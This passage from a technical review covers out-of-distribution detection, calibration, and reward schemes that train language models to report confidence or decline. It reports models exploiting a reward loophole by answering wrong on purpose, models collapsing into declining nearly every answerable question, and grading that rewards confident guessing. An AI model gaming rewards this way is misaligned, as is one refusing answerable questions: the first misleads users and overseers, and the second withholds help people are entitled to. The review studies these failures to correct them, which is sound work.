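The outliers used in training don't have to look like the ones the model meets later. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary web photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and other icons, with false alarms falling from 11% to 0.3%. But house numbers are an easy case, because they look so different from other images. Outliers that are too easy to recognize can also make the training less effective. In the text experiments, the network could tell Wikipedia sentences from the familiar text by superficial cues, and detection improved significantly when the researchers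 processed the sentences to resemble that text more closely.

Outlier exposure can also cause problems when some classes are rare, as they often are in medicine. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) argue in *MARVEL* that it can draw a network's capacity toward separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs and away from distinguishing rare classes, so the network may treat a rare disease as unfamiliar. Their system trains three classifiers with different assumptions about how common each class is, plus a separate component that only learns to recognize outliers. They report average FPR95 reductions of 8%, 13% and 37% over earlier methods on retinal, skin and tissue images. The system still needs a collection of outliers for training.

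### Confidence minimization on unlabeled data

If outlier exposure works best when the training outliers resemble those the model will encounter in use, an engineer might collect them where the model will be deployed. A hospital about to adopt a model usually has plenty of unlabeled scans, but nobody knows which of them are familiar to the model and which aren't. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) showed that an engineer can train on such a mixture without sorting it.

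The loss is the same as in outlier exposure, except that the second term applies to every unlabeled input, so it lowers confidence on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. The ordinary cross-entropy term raises confidence again only on familiar inputs, because the labeled training set contains similar inputs.

The table compares results for one type of network. Each false-alarm figure is an average over four unfamiliar datasets, with softmax confidence as the score.

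| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 30.9% | 73.9% | 72.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.7% | 6.6% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Confidence minimization | 93.6% | 1.0% | 71.2% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-100, changing the outliers cut false alarms from 59.4% to 2.6%. This is the clearest measure of how much worse outlier exposure performs with the wrong outliers. The test also favored confidence minimization, which had trained on 5,000 unlabeled images that included samples from the same unfamiliar collection as the test. The method would not have this advantage with a new kind of input that appeared after deployment.

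Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a larger transformer, it fell only from 79.6% to 78.9%. The ImageNet model's false-alarm rate dropped from 54% to 3% against iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, but only from 73% to 36% against photographs of places.

The method did much worse when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. Choi and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each CIFAR collection and treated the other half as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and accuracy fell by about one point. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.74 and accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 78.3% to 71.8%. Their summary reports an AUROC gain of nearly three points on this task, but it compares the method with a more elaborate one that did worse than plain softmax confidence.

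Confidence minimization also conflicts with calibration. Choi and colleagues prove that a model that minimizes their loss perfectly is never more confident than it should be, and is always less confident than it should be on inputs whose true label is clear. The size of the gap follows from the loss. Suppose that there are K classes, each familiar image has one certain label, and a share s of the unlabeled images are familiar. The best probability for the correct class is then

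(1 + λs/K) / (1 + λs)

With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and half of the unlabeled images familiar, the ideal model would classify every familiar image correctly but report only 1.025/1.25 = 82% confidence. On unfamiliar images, it would give each class 10%. It would therefore separate the two groups perfectly but still have a calibration error of 18 percentage points on familiar images.

Choi and colleagues accept this because they want the model to abstain when appropriate, and a cautious lower bound is enough for that. A real network does not reach the ideal, and they take their plot of confidence on CIFAR-100 to suggest that the model was underconfident only on unfamiliar images. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, warn that the penalty can make a model too conservative on familiar inputs. To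 correct for this, they add a penalty on miscalibration during training and a separate network that rejects inputs where it predicts that confidence and accuracy will differ. The combination gave the best results in their comparison, but only when it rejected a large enough number of inputs.

### Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks

Unlike the methods so far, a deep ensemble does not need examples of inputs the network should be unsure about. Engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights, then average the class probabilities. The networks all fit the training data, so their predictions should agree on familiar inputs. Training has not forced their predictions to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement may be a sign of missing knowledge.

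Suppose that five networks give an image probabilities of 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% for "cat". The average is 50%. Five networks that each give 50% have the same average, but they all rate the image as ambiguous. One way to tell these cases apart is to measure uncertainty as entropy and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks' outputs from the entropy of their averaged output. The difference is about 0.5 bits for the first group and zero for the second.

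Averaging also softens the effect that Hein and colleagues described. Far from the training data, each ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the largest share of networks that predict the same class. That share is 60% if five networks split three to two, but it is still 100% if all five make the same mistake. Networks trained on the same data with the same objective often make the same mistakes, which is the main weakness of the method.

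Choi and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with a single network on data that had shifted but still had valid labels. They included a second version of confidence minimization, which targets errors. It lowers the network's confidence on labeled validation images it got wrong and trains it normally on those it got right. The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, so higher is better.

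| Shifted test data | One network | Ensemble of five | Further training on validation data | Confidence minimization on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 70.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Birds against unusual backgrounds | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Tumor slides from new hospitals | 82.2 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Satellite images from later years | 74.5 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

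The ensemble clearly helped on corrupted images and satellite images. On tumor slides, it raised plain accuracy from 63% to 72%, but the overall measure did not improve, and results varied a lot between runs. Confidence minimization beat the ensemble on three of the four datasets, with about a fifth of the computation. Some of that advantage comes from the extra labeled data. Just training the network further on the same validation images gave most of the gain on corrupted images and nearly all of it on satellite images. The confidence penalty itself made a large difference only on the tumor slides.

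Unlike confidence minimization, an ensemble usually improves accuracy on familiar data. Accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.4% to 62.5% on the satellite images. But an ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and, unless engineers find a way to compress it, five times as much to process each input after deployment.

Engineers can also train an ensemble on examples that its networks should disagree about. Choi and colleagues compared their method, confidence minimization, with an earlier one called ERD, which trains several networks with the help of unlabeled data and measures their disagreement. When the unfamiliar inputs came from collections that looked quite different from CIFAR-100, ERD had a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, compared with 4.6% for confidence minimization on a network of the same type, but ERD took three times the computation. When the unfamiliar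 inputs came from half of the CIFAR-100 classes, ERD's rate was 75%, worse than the 69% of an ordinary network.

A Bayesian neural network takes the idea of an ensemble further. Instead of a handful of trained networks, it learns a probability distribution over the weights. Training looks for a distribution q that minimizes

average training loss under q + β · KL(q ‖ prior)

The prior is a distribution chosen before training, and KL measures how much q differs from it. The system predicts by drawing several sets of weights from q and averaging their outputs. Weights that the data determine closely vary little between draws. In principle, the others should vary more, making the outputs disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

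In practice, no one can compute the ideal distribution for a network with millions of weights. A common shortcut treats the weights as independent and gives each its own normal distribution, storing an average and a spread for every weight. Huang and colleagues point out that with such approximations and a poorly chosen prior, Bayesian networks may not improve calibration on familiar data. Even if calibration does improve, unfamiliar inputs may not become easier to detect, so their own Bayesian method also includes confidence minimization with unfamiliar examples.

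### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge with a single network and a single pass. For each class k, it outputs a number eₖ ≥ 0, the amount of evidence for that class. With K classes, the total strength is S = K + Σₖ eₖ. The probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S, and the network's lack of evidence, or vacuity, is K/S.

| Cat evidence | Dog evidence | Probability of "cat" | Vacuity |
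|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The second row could be a blurry animal and the third an airplane. Softmax would give 50–50 in both cases, while vacuity separates them.

The difficulty is in getting the network to output evidence that deserves the name. Its training examples have labels for the class, but none for the correct amount of evidence. One common form of the loss has two parts, a cross-entropy averaged over the class probabilities that the evidence allows, and a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from zero evidence. For a sufficiently flexible network, the minimum of this loss on any training input is at

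eₖ = (true probability of class k) / λ

The evidence therefore always adds up to 1/λ. With two classes and λ = 0.1, vacuity is 2/12, or 0.17, whether the network has seen ten similar examples or ten million. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.02. On familiar inputs, vacuity mostly reflects the developer's choice of λ, so it is a misleading measure of how much the network has learned.

The loss also doesn't constrain the evidence for inputs outside the training data, where it should be low. With a ReLU network, scaling up an input can make the evidence grow without limit, so vacuity approaches zero when it should approach one. As with softmax, developers have to add something to training to prevent this.

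Experimental results are mixed. *Addressing Deep Learning Model Calibration Using Evidential Neural Networks And Uncertainty-Aware Training* tested two networks on handwritten digits and cardiac MRI scans. Both networks were already well calibrated on the digits, and the evidential version did not improve calibration and sometimes reduced accuracy. On the MRI scans, it significantly improved calibration for the larger network, ResNet18. Calibration for the smaller network, LeNet5, improved only when the researchers combined the evidential output with another training method that penalizes misplaced confidence.

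*Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (2026) describes GUIDE, a small, separate evidential model that attaches to a finished classifier and takes its internal features as input. GUIDE learns when to be uncertain, and by how much, from inputs with added noise. These inputs supply the examples that the basic evidential loss lacks, but what GUIDE learns from them may not carry over to new classes. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, the benefit of training on noise did not carry over to new classes for CIFAR-100.

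### Warming up on noise before training

The same question hangs over the noise warm-up developed by Cheon and Paik, which uses noise only before the network sees any real data.

In one preprint, the network first trains on images of random noise, each with a label drawn at random from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Both the images and the labels are new at every step, so the network has nothing to memorize. Accuracy stays at 10%, but the loss still falls because the network learns to stop favoring any class. The network then trains on real images as usual.

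When all ten labels are equally likely, the expected cross-entropy on a noise image is −(1/10) Σₖ log pₖ, the same penalty that outlier exposure applies to an outlier. Noise warm-up is therefore outlier exposure with noise as the outliers, except that it stops before real training starts. Nothing in the later training keeps confidence on noise low, so any lasting benefit must come from the starting weights.

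To show that overconfidence begins with these weights, Cheon and Paik first examined a tiny network with two input values and two classes. Before any training, it was highly confident in some areas of the input space and favored one class over the other. The warm-up brought confidence close to 50% nearly everywhere. Larger networks behaved similarly. Their confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers also fell to near chance during the warm-up, although they had been trained only on noise.

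The main experiments used fully connected networks with two to six layers of 256 units, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The warm-up reduced the expected calibration error for every combination of depth and dataset size, and reduced it most for deep networks trained on few images. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the remaining gap between average confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly from zero (P = 0.43).

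The warm-up also raised ordinary accuracy. To check that this did not explain the better calibration, Cheon and Paik compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was equal. The networks with the warm-up were still better calibrated. When trained on CIFAR-10, these networks were also less confident on images of house numbers and better at separating them from familiar images. The paper reports significance tests for these comparisons but shows the sizes of the gains only in plots.

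These results are good evidence that starting weights can affect calibration in small networks. The evidence about unfamiliar inputs is much weaker, because the only unfamiliar images in the detection test were house numbers, from the same collection on which Hein and colleagues' noise penalty succeeded. CIFAR-100, where that penalty failed, would be a much better test of whether the warm-up helps with new classes that resemble the old ones.

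The preprint also compares the warm-up only with the same networks without it, while an engineer deciding whether to use it would want to see it compared with an ensemble or outlier exposure. Setting the last layer's weights and biases to zero at the start would take less compute, and it would also test whether high initial confidence causes the problem, because the network would give every class the same probability without any warm-up. If that explanation is right, this should help about as much as the warm-up does; if it doesn't, the warm-up must be changing something else in the network.

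Newer image models also complicate the explanation. Hekler (2025) found that, unlike earlier models, they are consistently underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration improves under distribution shift. Developers normally start training these models from random weights too, so random weights alone aren't enough to make a finished model overconfident. Hekler also found that results from web photographs transferred poorly to four collections of biomedical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers in both older and newer generations. A method that corrects overconfidence in small networks might have little to correct in a large one, or could even worsen underconfidence.

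KAIST expects the technique to apply to the initialization of "nearly all deep learning models", including generative AI. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks and did not test the method in real applications. They are confident that it will work for any model whose final output is a set of probabilities, including language models, but their preprint contains no experiment on a language model. Many teams also adapt a pretrained model instead of training one from random weights. It is too late for them to add the warm-up, so they can benefit from it only if the original developer did it.

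## Training a language model to state its confidence or decline

Teams that adapt a pretrained language model can't change its starting weights, but they can change the rewards used later in training, when the model practices answering questions. The difficulty is finding a reward that makes the model state low confidence or decline when it is likely to be wrong, and not otherwise.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

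*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident false answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

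Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions. But most benchmarks and the usual training rewards give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, and developers train their models to do well on these benchmarks. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on the remaining 40, gets 4 right and scores 64. The guessing model ranks higher, although it gives 36 wrong answers and the other model gives none.

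Asking a model to be careful may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing "I don't know", and they doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while those benchmarks favor guessing. A later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. Developers don't have to wait for new benchmarks, because they choose their own training rewards.

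### A reward for accurate confidence

In RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues developed, the model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% confidence costs 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

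p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². When p = 0.7, stating q = 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating q = 1 gives 0.40. The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

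The reward for a right answer is essential because, under the squared penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence would do worse, losing 0.21 per question on average.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards favor a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence over an honest attempt, and tested whether models exploit this loophole. If the squared penalty on stated confidence has twice the weight of the reward for correctness, the deliberately wrong answer earns more reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring probabilities, the threshold is about 65%.

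The table gives the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training with each reward. The questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Tan and colleagues removed two paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
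| Correctness and double squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, where a deliberately wrong answer is most advantageous. How readily a model learns to give such answers also depends on the data. The double penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of math problems but made almost no difference on another.

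The squared penalty treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish one more than the other without opening the loophole, and in most of their tests the models' confidence shifted in the intended direction. A developer who considers overconfident errors especially harmful could use such a reward to make a model lean toward underconfidence.

### RLCR against a separate classifier

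Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model could not answer many questions reliably.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. They also tried a linear probe, a much smaller predictor that uses the ordinary model's internal features as input. The figures for unseen data are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, math, science and common sense.

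| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
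| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but the model's stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On the unseen datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about what models learn from right-or-wrong rewards.

RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on the unseen datasets as on HotpotQA. Its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning shrank from 0.34 to 0.25, and its advantage over the classifier from 0.04 to 0.03. The model's stated confidence on the unseen datasets is too unreliable to take at face value, because it differed from accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often high on new kinds of question, and that the model may still give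 high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

RLCR's ranking of answers by confidence worsened much less than its calibration. Its AUROC barely changed, while the classifier's fell from 0.66 to 0.58. This makes RLCR a better choice than the calibration figures suggest for someone who only wants to check the least certain answers. However, these datasets are only a mild test of unfamiliar inputs. Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining probably covered all of their subjects, so they were new mainly with respect to its confidence training.

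RLCR did not have the same advantage in math. After training on 15,000 math problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on familiar problems, but the classifier was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. But this step lowered accuracy on unseen datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

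Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than from the uncertainty analysis the model writes before stating its confidence. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its average response from 249 to 113 tokens (fragments of text), close to the ordinary model's 92. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

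### Conflicting results on new subjects

Other researchers have had less success with the squared penalty. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a reward based on how much a model's answers vary. The researchers sampled several answers to each training question and measured the spread of their meanings as an entropy. They fitted a curve on held-out questions with known answers to convert this entropy into a probability of being wrong, then rewarded the model for stating a figure close to that probability. After training, the model needs to answer only once.

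Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on two sets of trivia questions, then tested on more trivia and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems not included in that training.

| Training | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the model reasons first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Squared penalty | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

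On GSM8K, training with the squared penalty left the model worse calibrated than it was without confidence training. But the model's confidence scores ranked its answers equally well under both rewards, so the problem was the level of confidence, not the ranking.

This is not a direct test of RLCR. Jenane and colleagues generated the answers beforehand and trained only the confidence, so their reward had no term for correctness. They also used different training questions and trained a small set of added weights, whereas Damani and colleagues trained the whole model. The 0.21 that Damani and colleagues report is an average over six datasets, including GSM8K, so the errors on some of them could still be large.

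Tan and colleagues' results rule out two explanations but don't establish the cause. The model could not have gained by answering wrongly on purpose, because its answers were fixed, and the squared penalty favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The more likely cause is the training questions and the signal the model learned from them. The entropy-based result also needs repeating on other subjects, because a given spread of answers may not imply the same chance of error in law or medicine as in trivia.

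In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested RLCR on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models as a baseline for a rival method. RLCR's ECE was between 0.18 and 0.24 on HotpotQA, far above the 0.03 originally reported, and averaged 0.16 to 0.19 on three unseen datasets. They also found that a Llama model trained with RLCR could state quite different confidence figures for the same answer.

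The paper's own method rewards right answers for agreeing with other sampled answers to the same question, and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Agreement then becomes a better sign that an answer is right. Over the four datasets, the method had an average ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for RLCR. But the operator has to sample several answers to every question after deployment, which takes extra computation, as it does when repeated sampling is used as an external check.

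### Training a model to decline

When a model states its confidence, someone else has to decide whether to use the answer. A developer can instead train the model to decline some questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and c, between 0 and 1, for declining. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p, so the model should answer when p is greater than c.

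In practice, this reward can train a model to decline every question. Reinforcement learning samples several responses to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose c, the reward for declining, is 0.4 and the model is right 25% of the time overall. Early in training, it can't distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Declining earns 0.4 and answering earns an average of 0.25, so training makes the model decline both kinds more often. Once it declines nearly every time, nearly all its responses earn the same reward, and training does little to make it answer again.

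*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using an equivalent reward that gives nothing for declining and deducts points for errors. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, the model kept answering, so the reward signal from those questions had caused it to decline the easy ones.

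Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this may not stop the model from learning to always decline. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both the penalty and the reward have less and less effect on the model as it approaches always declining. The average reward rises from below zero toward zero as the model stops answering, so the run appears to be going well. Developers can catch the problem by tracking coverage during training.

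The collapse occurs only if, among other conditions, answering every training question would lose points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that reported successes with three-way rewards may have used easier data. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps but began answering again after more than 6,000, though few developers would wait that long.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of the penalty a developer chose for wrong answers. GRPO, a popular algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group contains one answer and the rest are refusals, this division cancels out the size of the penalty. For example, a developer might set a penalty of 4.5 points so that the model answers only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. Once answers become rare, GRPO instead trains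 the model to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

Che and colleagues have the model answer every training question and report a confidence, and they apply a threshold only after deployment. This is close to RLCR, but they recommend giving correctness more weight. Under RLCR, the best average reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, and this curve is nearly flat close to zero. Raising p from 0% to 5% adds only 0.0025, so the reward does little to encourage improvement on the model's hardest questions. With Che and colleagues' approach, coverage in the 1.5B model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. They read the confidence from internal features with a small probe, so they did not test whether the model could state it in words.

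*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lets the model decline, but the reward for declining depends on the other sampled answers to the same question. A right answer receives a reward of up to 1, and a wrong one receives −1 or lower. With four other samples, the reward for declining is about 0.47 if all four are wrong and −0.47 if all four are right. Zhang and colleagues report that this lowered ECE by 31% on average across two models and three datasets. But if every sample declines, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the method would not help a model that already declines every question.

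### GracefulRL

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective itself. The ordinary three-way reward maximizes P(right) + c · P(declined). Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm falls steeply as its argument approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that has almost stopped giving right answers to give more of them. Suppose a model declines 98% of the time and is right 1% of the time, with c = 0.4 and a logit for each of the three outcomes. The gradient that raises the logit for right answers is then about 0.006 under the ordinary objective and 0.59 under GracefulRL.

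Under the new objective, it can also be best for the model to answer a question only some of the time. Suppose the model is right with probability a whenever it attempts a particular question. If a is at least c, it should always answer. If a is below c, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − a) of the time. With c = 0.8 and a = 0.5, that fraction is 40%, whereas the model would do best to always decline under the ordinary reward.

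The algorithm estimates these probabilities from sampled responses, so it still needs an occasional right answer to reinforce. In maze experiments, Arora and colleagues got better results with more samples per problem, particularly when c was high.

For math, two small Qwen3 models were trained to respond to five levels of caution, each set by an instruction added to the problem. The instructions ranged from attempting every problem (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On AIME, a hard high-school math competition, the larger model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

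At the careful setting, the model made far fewer errors and solved only slightly fewer problems, but its remaining answers were still unreliable. If 79.1% of answers were wrong at the optimistic setting, the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems there and at most 17.8% at the careful setting. At least a third of the answers it still gave were therefore wrong, although c = 0.8 is meant to favor answers with at least an 80% chance of being right.

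Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with RLCR plus a confidence threshold. They varied the threshold to trade errors against right answers, and GracefulRL solved more problems at a lower error rate throughout the range, for both models. They show most of this comparison as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the gap. GracefulRL also uses a different objective for solving problems, so some of its lead may come from better math and not from better decisions about when to decline. An advantage of RLCR is that an operator can set any threshold after training, while GracefulRL's models learned five settings.

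Training the decision directly is easier to justify when a model must take a series of actions, because a confidence figure for the final answer comes too late. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. They counted a game as a safe fallback if the model avoided every mine but did not finish. With no reward for the fallback, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With GracefulRL at c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. With an ordinary three-way reward at the same c, training collapsed, and the model neither won nor hit a mine in any game.

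There is some evidence that declining carries over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions from fields such as history and medicine, the larger math model's F1 score rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.59. F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, so it can rise simply because a model declines more often. If half of the questions were unanswerable, a model that declined everything would score 0.67.

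### What trained confidence measures

The strongest evidence that these methods have a limit on unfamiliar questions comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer's *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026). They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions from a probe on the models' internal features had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

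Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions were based on. They compared accuracy, the probability that a model gives to the correct option, with consistency, which measures how strongly it favors one option over the rest:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities / log(number of options)

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not that option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

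On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

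The same pattern appeared for individual questions: the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns from experience how well it does on familiar topics, but can rely only on the strength of its belief on others. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so errors it makes confidently and repeatedly may be impossible to detect from within the model.

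Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree would catch DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays, but it would miss a wrong date that a model gave every time. Such repeated errors may well be common, since the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues recorded in current models clustered on particular questions.

This may also explain why the entropy-based reward did well on GSM8K. It trains a model to report how much its answers vary, which is close to the signal that carried over between subjects in Yax and colleagues' experiments. If so, training on this signal mostly gives an operator the same information as repeated sampling, with less computation.

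Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without reasoning first, and measured their confidence before they answered. A model that works through a problem and then reviews its solution, as in RLCR, may detect errors that these models could not. Nobody has repeated the analysis on such a model, so it is unclear how much of RLCR's confidence on unseen questions reflects anything beyond consistency.

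### How often flagship models decline

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, counts wrong answers separately from refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of its questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model up to then, according to Live in the Future. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten, so it answered roughly 38% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 5%.

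Artificial Analysis also scores models by adding a point for each right answer and deducting one for each wrong answer. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models in its 2025 results scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. On the figures above, GPT-5.5 would score about 19 points per 100 questions. It declined so rarely that this score would come from how much it knows.

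GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6.2 Astra that Kelly and colleagues tested, so its figures may not describe OpenAI's current models. Kelly and colleagues also found that current models seldom decline when they are wrong, though most of the errors in their tests involved images. Anyone who chose a model by its accuracy on AA-Omniscience in April would have picked GPT-5.5 without knowing whether the 43 in every 100 responses that weren't correct were refusals or errors.

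## Scoring unfamiliarity in a model that is already trained

A team that can't or doesn't want to retrain its model can still compute a score that indicates how familiar each input is. Researchers have developed and tested most of these scores on image classifiers, where they can read every logit and internal feature.

The system usually accepts an input when this score is above a threshold, but some papers do the reverse. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) flags an input when its score is above the threshold. Some scores use only the logits, others need internal features, and many need statistics from the training data, which a customer who bought the model may not have.

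### Scores from the outputs

The simplest scores use only the logits zₖ that the classifier computes for its classes:

- highest probability: maxₖ pₖ
- highest logit: maxₖ zₖ
- energy score: log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher values mean more familiar. Many papers define energy as the negative of the last formula, so that unfamiliar inputs have high energy.

For example, the cat-or-dog classifier from the start gave 95% "cat" for logits of 4 and 1, and also for logits of −4 and −7.

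| Logits (cat, dog) | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
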